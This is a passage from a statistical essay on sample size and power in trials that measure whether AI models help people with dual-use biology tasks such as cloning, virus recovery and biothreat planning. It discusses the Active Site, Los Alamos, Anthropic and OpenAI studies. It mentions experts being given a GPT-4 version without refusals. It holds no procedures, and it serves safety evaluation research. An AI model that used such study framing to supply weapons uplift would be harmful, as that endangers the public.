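Forecasting both arms meant estimating the base rate and how much AI would add to it. The typical respondent estimated the base rate reasonably well. The overall median of 12% and the superforecasters' 8% both lie within the control arm's confidence interval, though the virologists' 30% does not. The AI arm's interval runs from about 2% to 12.6%, and even the superforecasters' 16% lies above it.

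Correcting each guess separately shows how much it affected power. The base rate can be set to the observed 6.6%. The true effect of AI is harder to estimate, because the observed risk ratio of 0.79 is based on nine successes in total. The next table instead assumes a true risk ratio of 1.32, with 76 people per arm. The 1.32 estimate is for the core sequence and comes from Hong and colleagues' model of all five tasks. It is also very uncertain.

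| What is corrected | Power, starting from the team's plan | Power, starting from the overall median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 76% |
| Base rate only (6.6%) | 46% | 50% |
| Risk ratio only (1.32) | 23% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 12% |

On these figures, the wrong assumption about AI's effect reduced the trial's power more than the wrong base rate did. Even if 18.8% of the control arm had succeeded, as planned, detecting a risk ratio of 1.32 would have required about 800 people per arm. But the data don't rule out that AI doubled people's chances of success and the AI arm was unlucky. In that case, the wrong base rate was the main reason the trial lacked power.

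The base rate also determines how much a non-significant result can rule out. If 12% of the control arm had succeeded, as the median respondent expected, and AI had again made no visible difference, there would have been about nine successes in the control arm and seven in the AI arm. The confidence interval for the risk ratio would then have ended at about 2, which excludes the forecast ratio of 2.25. With the actual five and four successes, the interval ended at 2.62 and did not exclude the forecast. The overestimate of AI made a significant result unlikely from the start, and the shortage of successes also made the non-significant result less informative than it could have been.

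### Forecasts of effects in social science

One trial is not enough to tell whether such overestimates are normal. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined the first 100 projects on a website where researchers post studies and invite others to predict the results. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger.

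Expertise in a study's field did not make forecasts more accurate, although academics did better than non-academics. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. Neither field expertise nor confidence is therefore a good reason for a trial designer to rely on one person's forecast.

Hong and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Vivalt when they discuss their unexpectedly low completion rates. DellaVigna and Vivalt studied how well people predict effects, meaning differences between groups, so their work fits the overestimate of what AI would add. It doesn't show that people also overestimate how many of the control arm will succeed, which is what the team got wrong in its figures for cloning and virus production. The projects DellaVigna and Vivalt studied are also in social science, which is very different from beginners growing cells.

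If forecasts are too high but still informative, a designer can shrink them instead of discarding them. The Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that supplied the data, advises researchers to average even a small crowd of forecasts, adjust the average towards realistic benchmarks, and give more weight to people who have been accurate before. Shrinking the expected gain can greatly increase the required sample size. If a designer keeps the median forecast of 12% for the control arm but cuts the expected gain from AI by a third, from 15 percentage points to 10, the trial needs about 240 people per arm instead of 118. The one-third cut is only an illustration, and nobody has yet compared forecasts with results across enough uplift trials to know the right discount.

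### Why specialists misjudge beginners

Virologists know far more than superforecasters about growing cells and assembling DNA, so their forecasts need explaining. The typical virologist must have overrated beginners on at least two of the three tasks, or underrated the constraints of the trial. Misjudging how success on the three tasks combines can't fully explain the error, because if 30% of people complete all three, at least 30% must complete each one. In the control arm, only 18.4% managed cloning and 11.8% virus production.

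One likely cause is what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments in which participants studied trivia questions and then estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. The participants' own knowledge consistently distorted their estimates. Other experiments have found that warning people about the bias does not reduce it, so telling a virologist to think like a beginner would probably not help much.

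A simple model treats the expert's estimate as a weighted average of two success rates:

estimate = w × (rate for people like the expert) + (1 − w) × (true rate for novices)

The weight w measures the strength of the curse. It ranges from 0, where the expert judges novices correctly, to 1, where the expert assumes that everyone is as capable as a colleague. Suppose a virologist thinks that 90% of trained colleagues would finish the core sequence in eight weeks. If the true rate for novices is 6.6%, an estimate of 30% for novices corresponds to a w of 0.28. An expert can thus put most of the weight on the true novice rate and still give an estimate more than four times that rate, because the rate for colleagues is so much higher.

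Lack of feedback is probably another cause. *Expert Status and Performance* points out that judgment improves with experience in fields such as weather forecasting, where experts get immediate, unambiguous and personal feedback. The beginners virologists see are mostly students whom a laboratory has selected and is training. Virologists almost never see how an unselected beginner does after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory without an instructor. Their experience may even mislead them, since the students who struggle most are less likely to stay in the laboratory.

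Specialists may also be too optimistic about work in their own area. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that researchers gave a replication at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of forecasts within their identified expertise, compared with 51% of forecasts outside it. Forecasts within their expertise were also slightly less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. This evidence is only suggestive, because repeating a published experiment is different from teaching oneself to do one.

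None of these explanations means that specialists always overestimate success. Parry and colleagues note that experts disagree strongly about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up by working beside someone skilled. An expert who thinks it essential would expect almost no unaided beginners to succeed. In the trial, more than half of the control arm learned cell culture without a mentor. The 17 virologists whose median estimate was 30% could have included experts on both sides of this disagreement, and a trial designer who consulted only one or two of them might have been given almost any estimate.

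### Asking for a range

Experts disagree and are often wrong, so it makes sense to ask them for more than one number. In a common format, each person gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Starting with the two extremes makes people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a figure. In many versions, people answer privately, see one another's answers without names, discuss the reasons and then revise. Agreement after the discussion does not prove accuracy, because people can also converge on a wrong answer.

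The format of the questions can affect the answers too. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, varied how they asked for predictions about three studies in development economics. Most variations made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. For a rare outcome, a slider from 0% to 100% could therefore inflate forecasts of the base rate, and letting people type a number might work better.

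It also helps to ask experts about each task separately and to describe the conditions fully, including the time limit, the standard for success and the rule about which task comes first. A virologist may have a good idea of how hard cloning is but no idea how much of an eight-week schedule it would take. However, experts probably can't estimate the correlation between tasks.

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest working out the average effect from the effects on individuals. With a pass-or-fail outcome, AI raises the success rate only through people who would fail without it and succeed with it, minus any whom it causes to fail. The team's plan therefore implied that at least 21.6% of all beginners would fail the whole sequence without AI and complete it with AI. A designer can ask who those people are. Suppose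 one beginner in ten would come close to finishing without AI, and AI would enable half of them to finish. The success rate would then rise by five percentage points, from 6.6% to 11.6%, and detecting that rise takes about 565 people per arm.

Designers who have a range of base-rate estimates need to plan for more than the best guess. Suppose experts put the base rate between 5% and 25%, with a best guess of 12%, and the designer expects AI to multiply it by 2.25. A trial with 118 people per arm has 90% power at the best guess but only about 55% at the low end. Keeping 90% power at the low end would take about 325 people per arm. If that is too expensive, the team can still run the smaller trial, but it should state beforehand that it is relying on at least about 10% of the control arm succeeding.

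## What a pilot of ten people can show

A team can give the task to a few people first and see how many succeed, instead of relying on experts. A pilot gives real results, but often from so few people that luck strongly affects the success rate. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and the small trials that AI developers run on their own models both illustrate this problem.

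### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten of the laboratory's employees who had never done this kind of work. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Everyone had to put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (the substance the body turns into insulin), and prepare the cells for a machine that detects it. The work took three days, each day's work depended on the previous day's, and people who failed could try once more.

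The table gives the results for three definitions of success. The last two columns come from applying Fisher's exact test and the standard sample-size formula to the counts.

| Definition of success | Internet only | With ChatGPT | One-sided p-value | People per arm for 90% power, if these rates were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 | 24 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | 88 |
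| Machine detected proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 105 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but only by one or two people. A designer who took the results at face value could put the base rate at 20%, 40% or 60%, and plan a main trial with 24 people per arm or with more than four times as many.

With five people per arm, the result is significant only if at least four more people succeed with AI than without it. Even if AI raised the true success rate from 20% to 80%, the trial would reach significance only about 38% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacked the power for a significant result. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

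### Looking for mechanisms instead of significance

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. They say people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, the outcome is too hard to measure, and nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather divide the task into segments, record the mistakes people make in each, and give observers' notes as much weight as the numbers.

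The team's notes describe problems that early runs exposed. Volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. They also found the interface distracting. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve these problems, although people then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

A few people are enough to discover a common problem of this sort. If 30% of users would run into it, a group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of ten has a 97% chance. But a group this small can't show whether the problem affects 30% of users or 60%, or whether the AI helps more than it hinders. The differences between people are also a reason to randomise more of them, since larger groups are more likely to be alike on average. Developers also rely partly on uplift trials to decide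 whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

The Los Alamos team also recommends choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, so there is room for AI to help. If a task is too easy, they suggest limiting the time, leaving out reagents or mislabelling samples. This works if AI can get many people past the obstacle. The Active Site trial had a base rate of only 6.6%, close to this ideal, but its AI arm did no better. When a task is hard for reasons that AI can't help with, a low base rate leaves researchers with few successes to compare. Each new obstacle also changes the base rate, so the team would have to pilot the task again.

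Romero-Severson and colleagues base their rule of thumb for sample size on how persistent an attacker would be. They suggest at least 100 people in the AI group if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people. A single success also would not show that AI was responsible for it.

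### Small trials in developers' system cards

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial had 8 to 10 people per group. Anthropic's 2026 system cards (reports on the abilities and risks of its new models) describe several more trials, none much larger.

| System card | Task | Who took part | Reported result |
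|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | 6 with internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview group "significantly" better than internet only |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Plan a catastrophic biological agent | 10 with AI, no control arm described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
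| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Plan involving a novel chemical agent | 3 with internet only, 7 with AI | "Significant uplift" |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Plan a catastrophic biological scenario | 5 teams of three, all with AI | No plan free of critical gaps |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Protect a crop from an engineered disease | 3 specialist and 3 generalist teams, all with AI | Two generalist teams beat all the specialists |
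| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Protect a crop from an engineered disease | 2 specialist and 3 generalist teams, all with AI | Specialists marginally ahead |

Anthropic gives no scores for the two groups in the June chemistry trial, and may be using "significant" in its everyday sense. If the outcome had been pass or fail, Fisher's test could have reached significance only if all three people without AI had failed and at least six of the seven with AI had passed. Three controls also give almost no information about the base rate, because even if all three failed, the true success rate without AI could be as high as 71%.

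The crop exercise tested whether AI lets general biologists match specialists. Anthropic called the June result the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might help with novel weapons. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two of six places about one time in five by chance. In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model and the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The change of model may have mattered, but reversals like this are to be expected when comparing five or six teams.

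Neither exercise had a group without AI, so researchers had to ask people what would have happened without it. In June, graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In September, seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. These are guesses about a base rate, and they have the same weaknesses as those in the laboratory trial.

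In the virus protocol trial, Anthropic counted critical failures, mistakes that would each ruin the whole procedure. The average was 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 (tested in an earlier round), 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than its predecessor, or its ten users may have been weaker. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days to complete their 16 hours of work, while the others had three.

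### Ten people and a base rate

In the trial where ten people planned a biological agent, Anthropic said it would consider one plan notable if it was judged both credible and substantially uplifted by the model. No participant produced such a plan. How reassuring this result is depends on how often a group of ten would fail to produce one even if some people could.

An exact confidence interval answers this without the normal approximation. It contains every true rate at which the observed number of successes or more, and the observed number or fewer, each have a probability of at least 2.5%. With no successes in ten, the upper limit is the rate p at which (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which is 30.8%. The table gives the interval for zero, one or two successes, and the probability of each result at three possible true rates.

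| Successes in 10 | Exact 95% interval | Chance if the true rate is 5% | Chance if it is 10% | Chance if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | 32% | 39% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | 7% | 19% | 30% |

If one in ten such participants could produce a notable plan, Anthropic's trial would still have had a 35% chance of finding none. A designer who uses a pilot of ten to estimate the base rate could also overestimate it. At the same true rate of 10%, 26% of pilots would show a rate of 20% or more, and only 39% would show exactly 10%.

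### Going ahead when the pilot looks good

These errors make some trials too small and others too large, but they don't balance out, because teams can't afford the large ones.

Suppose the true base rate is 10%, AI doubles it, and a team has money for 100 people per arm, although 90% power requires about 217. The team pilots the task on ten people without AI and puts their success rate into the sample-size formula. If nobody succeeds, the formula gives no finite answer, and if one person succeeds, it gives 217, so in both cases the team abandons the study. If two succeed, the formula gives 88 per arm, and if more succeed, it gives fewer. The team therefore goes ahead only when the pilot overestimates the base rate, which happens 26% of the time, and its trial then has at most 59% power.

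In *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, Albers and Lakens (2018) simulated researchers who use a pilot's effect size to plan the main study and drop the project if the required sample is too large. The studies that went ahead had less power than intended, even with no publication bias. Albers and Lakens call this follow-up bias. They also found that the choice of effect-size measure matters, and they advise against planning with eta-squared, a common measure.

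Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, shows how a pilot can lead researchers to abandon a worthwhile study. In his example, a pilot has three groups of 25 people, and the treatment has a medium-sized true effect, which a main study with about 159 people would detect 80% of the time. By chance, the pilot could easily show an effect so small that the main study would seem to need 957 people for the same chance of detection. Researchers who can't recruit that many will give up, and only those whose pilots happened to show larger effects will continue.

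### A sample size is an estimate too

Researchers report a confidence interval for a pilot's result but rarely for the sample size they calculate from it. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, treat the sample size as an estimate with its own error. They looked at 580 political science studies that were preregistered in 2024 and gave a reason for their sample size. In 84, the researchers took the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study, and in 246 they did not explain where their inputs came from.

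Liu and Yamamoto then simulated pilots to see how much the calculated sample sizes would vary. In one case, the true effect was an eighth of a standard deviation, so a main study needed 2,008 people in total for 80% power. They simulated 1,000 pilots of 100 people and calculated a sample size from each. The median was 112, and the middle 90% ranged from 12 to 7,109.

These figures appear to contain a mistake. By the paper's formula, the standardised effects from pilots of this size should have a standard error of 0.2, but the simulated effects vary about four times as much. The simulation apparently never divided by the outcome's standard deviation, which was 4. With the correct spread, the median would be about 1,200 and the middle 90% would run from about 150 to 135,000. The main conclusion still holds, because that range is too wide to plan a study from. But the paper overstates the uncertainty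 that remains after very large pilots. With 5,000 people, the range would be about 1,070 to 5,100, not the 311 to 170,683 that it reports.

The range is so wide because the required sample size grows as one over the square of the effect. A pilot that happens to find almost no effect therefore gives an enormous sample size, and Liu and Yamamoto prove that the calculated size has no finite average. Rare outcomes cause a similar problem when the designer assumes a constant risk ratio, because a pilot with no successes then implies an infinitely large sample.

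Some researchers calculate a sample size only when the pilot looks promising but falls short of significance. Liu and Yamamoto point out that this rule fixes the range of possible sample sizes before the pilot is run. If "promising" means an estimate between one and two standard errors above zero, such a pilot with 100 people always leads to a main study of about 200 to 785 people for 80% power.

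They recommend calculating the smallest effect that an affordable study could detect, then judging whether an effect of that size would matter. They think a pilot can still help by measuring how much the outcome varies, which lets researchers convert a standardised effect into real units. With a hundred people, researchers can estimate a standard deviation to within about 14%. A pilot helps less with a pass-or-fail outcome, because the variation depends on the base rate. If the true rate is 6%, a sample of a hundred gives an estimate to within about five percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rate itself.

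Gelman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about effect sizes. They imagine a medical pilot with 200 patients in which 94% survive with treatment and 90% without. The difference is four percentage points, and its standard error is also four. They call estimates like this "so noisy as to be essentially useless" for choosing a sample size.

### Would a larger pilot help?

A larger pilot would estimate the success rate more precisely, but it could need more people than the trial itself. Estimating a rate p to within d, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d² people. For a rate of 6% and a margin of three percentage points, that is about 240 people, all working without AI. The whole Active Site trial had 153 people, with 76 in the control arm.

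Even that pilot would leave the main trial's sample size uncertain. A base rate of 6%, give or take three points, could be as low as 3% or as high as 9%. To detect a doubling with 90% power, the trial would need about 816 people per arm at 3% and 245 at 9%.

Estimating an effect is more demanding. *Sample size planning for pilot studies* (2021) gives a method for making a pilot large enough to limit the chance that the main study will be underpowered. If a team aims for 90% power and accepts a one-in-five chance that the main study's power will fall below 80%, then by this method the pilot has to be more than two and a half times as large as the main study would need to be. A team that could run such a pilot would do better to treat it as the main study.

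A small pilot can reveal a large error in an assumed success rate. If the true base rate for the whole eight-week sequence was the 6.6% later observed, a control-only pilot of 60 people would have had about an 80% chance of ruling out the 18.8% assumed in planning. For cloning alone, ten people might have been enough. If the true control rate was the observed 18.4%, there was a 73% chance that two or fewer of the ten would succeed, and the exact confidence interval would then exclude the assumed 58.5%. For virus production, ten people would have had only about a 28% chance of ruling out the assumed 42%.

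### Errors that more people do not fix

All these calculations assume the pilot and the trial measure the same thing. When they don't, a larger pilot gives a more precise estimate of a different success rate from the one the trial will measure.

In the Los Alamos pilot, unlike a trial of unaided beginners, a specialist offered help when volunteers were stuck, and those who reached an impasse got brief guidance before their second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues did this so that everyone would get through as much of the task as possible, and they warn against treating the resulting success rate as the true rate. The volunteers also worked at a national laboratory, used materials that a technician had already tested, and had a three-day task rather than an eight-week one. A main trial without these advantages could have a much lower base rate.

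A pilot this small can't even show whether such a difference is real. Three of the five people in the control group finished within two attempts, while only 18.4% of Active Site's control arm succeeded at cloning, a related but different task. The difference in help could easily explain the gap, but so could luck, because the exact 95% confidence interval for three in five starts at 14.7%, below 18.4%.

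Luck is less likely to explain Active Site's own overestimate of the success rate for cloning. If the true rate was 18.4%, only about one in 250 pilots of ten people would show six or more successes. The pilot simulations behind the planned 58.5% therefore probably differed systematically from the trial, unless they involved only two or three people. A shorter or easier version of the task, or more experienced people, would have raised the success rate. Before paying for more pilot participants, a team should check that its pilot has the same kind of people, time limit, rules on help and standard for success as the trial.

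### What a small pilot is good for

*A call for greater transparency in piloting* (2025) lists other reasons to run a pilot, such as refining a new method, checking that it is feasible and testing the assumptions behind it. None of these requires a precise estimate of the success rate. A handful of people working under the trial's conditions would probably have exposed the problems with the micropipetting standard and the cloning yield that Active Site had to fix during its trial.

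A pilot can also show whether people use the AI at all. In Active Site's AI arm, participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Hong and colleagues suggest more training in future studies. If a pilot had shown several people barely using the models, the team could have extended its four-hour course before the trial began.

Teams that change a design after a pilot should report the change. *Promises and Pitfalls of Piloting* (2026) warns that hidden selection and flexible analysis can distort the main test's results. For example, if a team pilots four tasks and keeps the one on which AI seemed to help most, it should tell readers about the other three.

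### Planning from a cautious limit

A team that has only a small pilot can still allow for the uncertainty in the pilot's estimate. *Safeguard Power as a Protection Against Imprecise Power Estimates* recommends planning from a low estimate of the effect instead of the best one. Lakens explains that the usual choice is the lower limit of a 60% confidence interval. The true value lies below that limit about one time in five.

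The same idea works for a base rate, but which end of the interval is cautious depends on how the designer expects AI to help. If two of ten pilot participants succeed without AI, the exact 60% interval for the base rate runs from about 8.3% to 38%. The table shows the sample size at each end, for an effect that would raise success from the best guess of 20% to 40%.

| What stays constant | People per arm at 8.3% | At 20% | At 38% | Cautious limit |
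|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of 2 | 270 | 88 | 27 | Lower |
| Odds ratio of 2.67 | 163 | 88 | 72 | Lower |
| Risk difference of 20 points | 62 | 88 | 105 | Upper |

If the designer isn't sure which of the three will hold, it is safest to plan for 270 per arm, the largest figure in the table. When most people succeed without AI, the upper limit is the cautious one for an odds ratio.

Lakens notes that this approach makes a power analysis more conservative but not necessarily more accurate. With small pilots, it can also require more participants than any team could recruit. If only one of the ten had succeeded, the lower limit would be 2.2%, and detecting a doubling would take over 1,100 people per arm. If none had, the lower limit would be zero, and no trial would be large enough. A team in that position has to make the task easier, measure something more common, or start the main trial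 and use its first participants as the pilot.

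## Scores, steps and repeated tasks in place of one pass or fail

A pass-or-fail outcome yields little information when few people pass, because someone who almost finishes counts the same as someone who never starts. Researchers who can't recruit more people can learn more from each one by scoring work on a scale, recording how far each person gets, or setting many tasks. Misuse researchers also have a reason to limit recruitment, because everyone who takes part learns something about dangerous biology. OpenAI kept its trial of GPT-4 small partly for that reason.

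### Scoring answers out of ten

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 experts, who had biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4, its leading model at the time, as well. The experts assigned to GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had involved the AI. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

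With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI judged none of these gains statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

A trial that compares average scores does not need an assumed base rate. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

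n = 2(zα + zβ)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary, and δ is the gain the trial should detect. The designer still has to assume values for both. With a one-sided 5% test, 90% power and a gain of one point, the trial needs 39 people per arm if σ is 1.5 points, 69 if it is 2, and 107 if it is 2.5.

A wrong guess about the spread of scores usually matters less than a wrong guess about a low base rate. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can't exceed about 4.5, and a small pilot nearly always gives a usable estimate of it. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation probably lies between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate from a pilot of ten people. The required sample could still be half or three times the calculated size, but it would not be infinite, as it is when nobody in a pilot passes.

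The spread depends on who takes part. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a similar study by the RAND Corporation in which teams planned biological attacks. One team experienced with language models scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. A pilot whose participants are alike would underestimate the spread in a trial with more varied participants.

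Scores are also uninformative if nearly everyone gets the same one. OpenAI saw low innovation scores across the board, so that scale had little chance of showing a difference. On its accuracy scale, someone who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same category, even correct ones. Walsh points out that such a person could score about the same as someone who found nothing. OpenAI had a good reason for the rule, since failure at a basic step would prevent success later. But the rule brings back part of the problem with pass or fail, because it discards what people did after their first mistake.

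### Did the correction decide the verdict?

OpenAI tested five measures on each of five tasks in two groups of participants, making 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference, one would expect two or three comparisons to be significant at the 5% level by chance. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.1%.

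This protection against false alarms greatly reduces power. With 25 people per arm, a trial has 90% power to detect a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations at the 5% level. At the 0.1% level, its power to detect the same gain is about 40%.

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. It presumably means the experts' gain, which was much larger. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argues that the correction was a mistake because it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He says this study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate.

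Marcus is right that the main question needed only one or two tests. If OpenAI had named average accuracy as its primary outcome in advance, it could have tested it without correcting for the other four. But if researchers measure five things and pick one after seeing the results, the ordinary 5% threshold is too lenient. Even with accuracy chosen in advance, separate tests for experts and students would call for a threshold of about 2.5% each. Whether a result counts as significant can depend on whether a primary outcome was named in advance, and the dispute gives no reason to treat either "significant" or "not significant" as the study's real finding.

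Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every one. He also points to the formulation task, on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's threshold for concern, compared with one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 for those counts. Even if the true rates were 16% and 4%, a trial of this size would have had only about 40% power to detect the difference.

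### The smallest gain that matters

OpenAI set that threshold at 8 out of 10 to see whether the gains mattered in practice. Only a score of 10 meant full success, but very few people scored 9 or 10 except on the ideation task. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Marcus objects that thresholds throw away information, and the loss can be large. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and AI adds one point to everyone's score. The share of people scoring at least 8 then rises from 6.7% to 15.9%. To detect this effect with 90% power, a trial needs 69 people per arm if it compares average scores, and about 200 per arm if it counts how many people reach 8.

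The threshold is still useful because it gives the score a practical meaning. It is hard to say whether one extra point should worry anyone, but somewhat easier to say whether it would matter if twice as many people could produce a nearly complete answer. A designer could decide what increase in the share of people reaching the threshold would matter, convert that increase into points, and run the main test on the average score. The conversion assumes that AI helps everyone equally. If AI mainly helps people who score 2 or 3, the average could rise without any more people reaching 8.

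The sample size depends heavily on the smallest gain a trial is designed to detect. OpenAI said it would use its results to plan later studies. If the experts' average scores across the five tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a trial to detect the observed gain of 0.88 points would need about 50 people per arm, and a trial to detect a gain of half a point would need 154. As with a pilot, a designer can't use the observed gain to decide which of the two trials to run.

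OpenAI wrote that nobody had established how large an effect would be meaningful, and two years later Hong and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Gupta and colleagues took the more useful approach of defining a threshold for uplift and running their study against it. With about 40 people in each of their groups, a comparison of average scores has 90% power only for differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. A lower threshold would need larger groups.

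Once researchers have chosen the smallest gain that matters, they can compare the confidence interval with it. If the experts' averages had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for their gain would run from about zero to 1.7 points. "At most a mild uplift" would be a fair summary only if a gain of 1.7 points counts as mild. Walsh adds that the same differences could have been significant with more participants, which is another reason to judge the size of the gain separately from its p-value.

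Sources also disagree about how strict the significance test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. At 90% power, a two-sided test at that level needs about 60% more people than one at 5%. OpenAI argued that when a study serves as a warning system, missing a real danger can be far worse than a false alarm. The strict level makes sense for announcing that AI helps people, but the upper end of the confidence interval matters more when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and a stricter test does not lower it.

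### Many answers from each person

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI had a large effect even though beginners without it rarely succeeded. Participants answered difficult biology questions or solved related problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten people with backgrounds outside science and engineering answered many written questions over two months, alternating between internet only and internet plus AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one coding task each, in one of these two conditions.

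After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to accuracy with AI of about 12% to 27% if accuracy without it is 5%.

The base rate was slightly lower than the 6.6% in Active Site's laboratory trial, but the effect was much larger. A one-sided test needs about 115 independent results per arm to detect a rise from 5% to 17% with 90% power, compared with 474 for a doubling. If AI had tripled the share of people who finished the laboratory sequence, as it tripled accuracy here, even Active Site's trial would have had about 77% power.

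The other advantage was the number of answers. Zhang and colleagues' allocation implies at least 394 written answers from the ten people, or about 40 each. But 40 answers from one person are worth less than one answer from each of 40 people, because a capable person tends to do well on many questions. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

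Suppose 40 people answer 10 questions each and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 answers are worth about 108 independent ones, compared with 40 if each person answered one question. If each person answers 100 questions, the 4,000 answers are worth only about 130, and adding more questions can never raise that above 133. Recruiting more people helps more. If 80 people answer five questions each, the 400 answers are worth about 182.

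If each of the ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had stayed in one condition, their 394 answers would have provided about as much information as 31 independent answers, assuming ρ is 0.3. Participants instead alternated between conditions, which largely cancelled out differences in their general ability and preserved far more of the study's power. Alternating doesn't cancel out differences in how much AI helps each person, and ten people are too few to show how much those differences matter.

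*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an even smaller study of this kind, in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent. The effect was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to examine whether AI helped more in some fields than in others. All five participants also co-authored the study, so their expectations could have affected their work. With 20 papers but only five people, the study gives some idea of how well the result would hold for other papers, but much less of how well it would hold for other researchers.

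Repeated measurements add little when they are highly correlated. Zhang and colleagues collected a best guess every 30 minutes, which shows when AI helps, but a person's successive guesses at one question are likely to be very similar. If their correlation is 0.9, three guesses provide about as much information as 1.07 independent ones. Partial credit probably adds more. On questions with several correct choices, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many choices separated each answer from the right one, and people with AI were closer at every checkpoint. On one coding task, neither group scored anything, so a larger sample would probably have shown little about how much AI helps with it.

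The study has other weaknesses. Participants chose tasks from a list that fixed only their starting condition, so assignment was less strict than in an ordinary randomised trial. A few also found some of the questions online. These problems probably don't explain such a large gain, since people with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task for which participants received the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 0.58 on it and people with AI scored 0.53.

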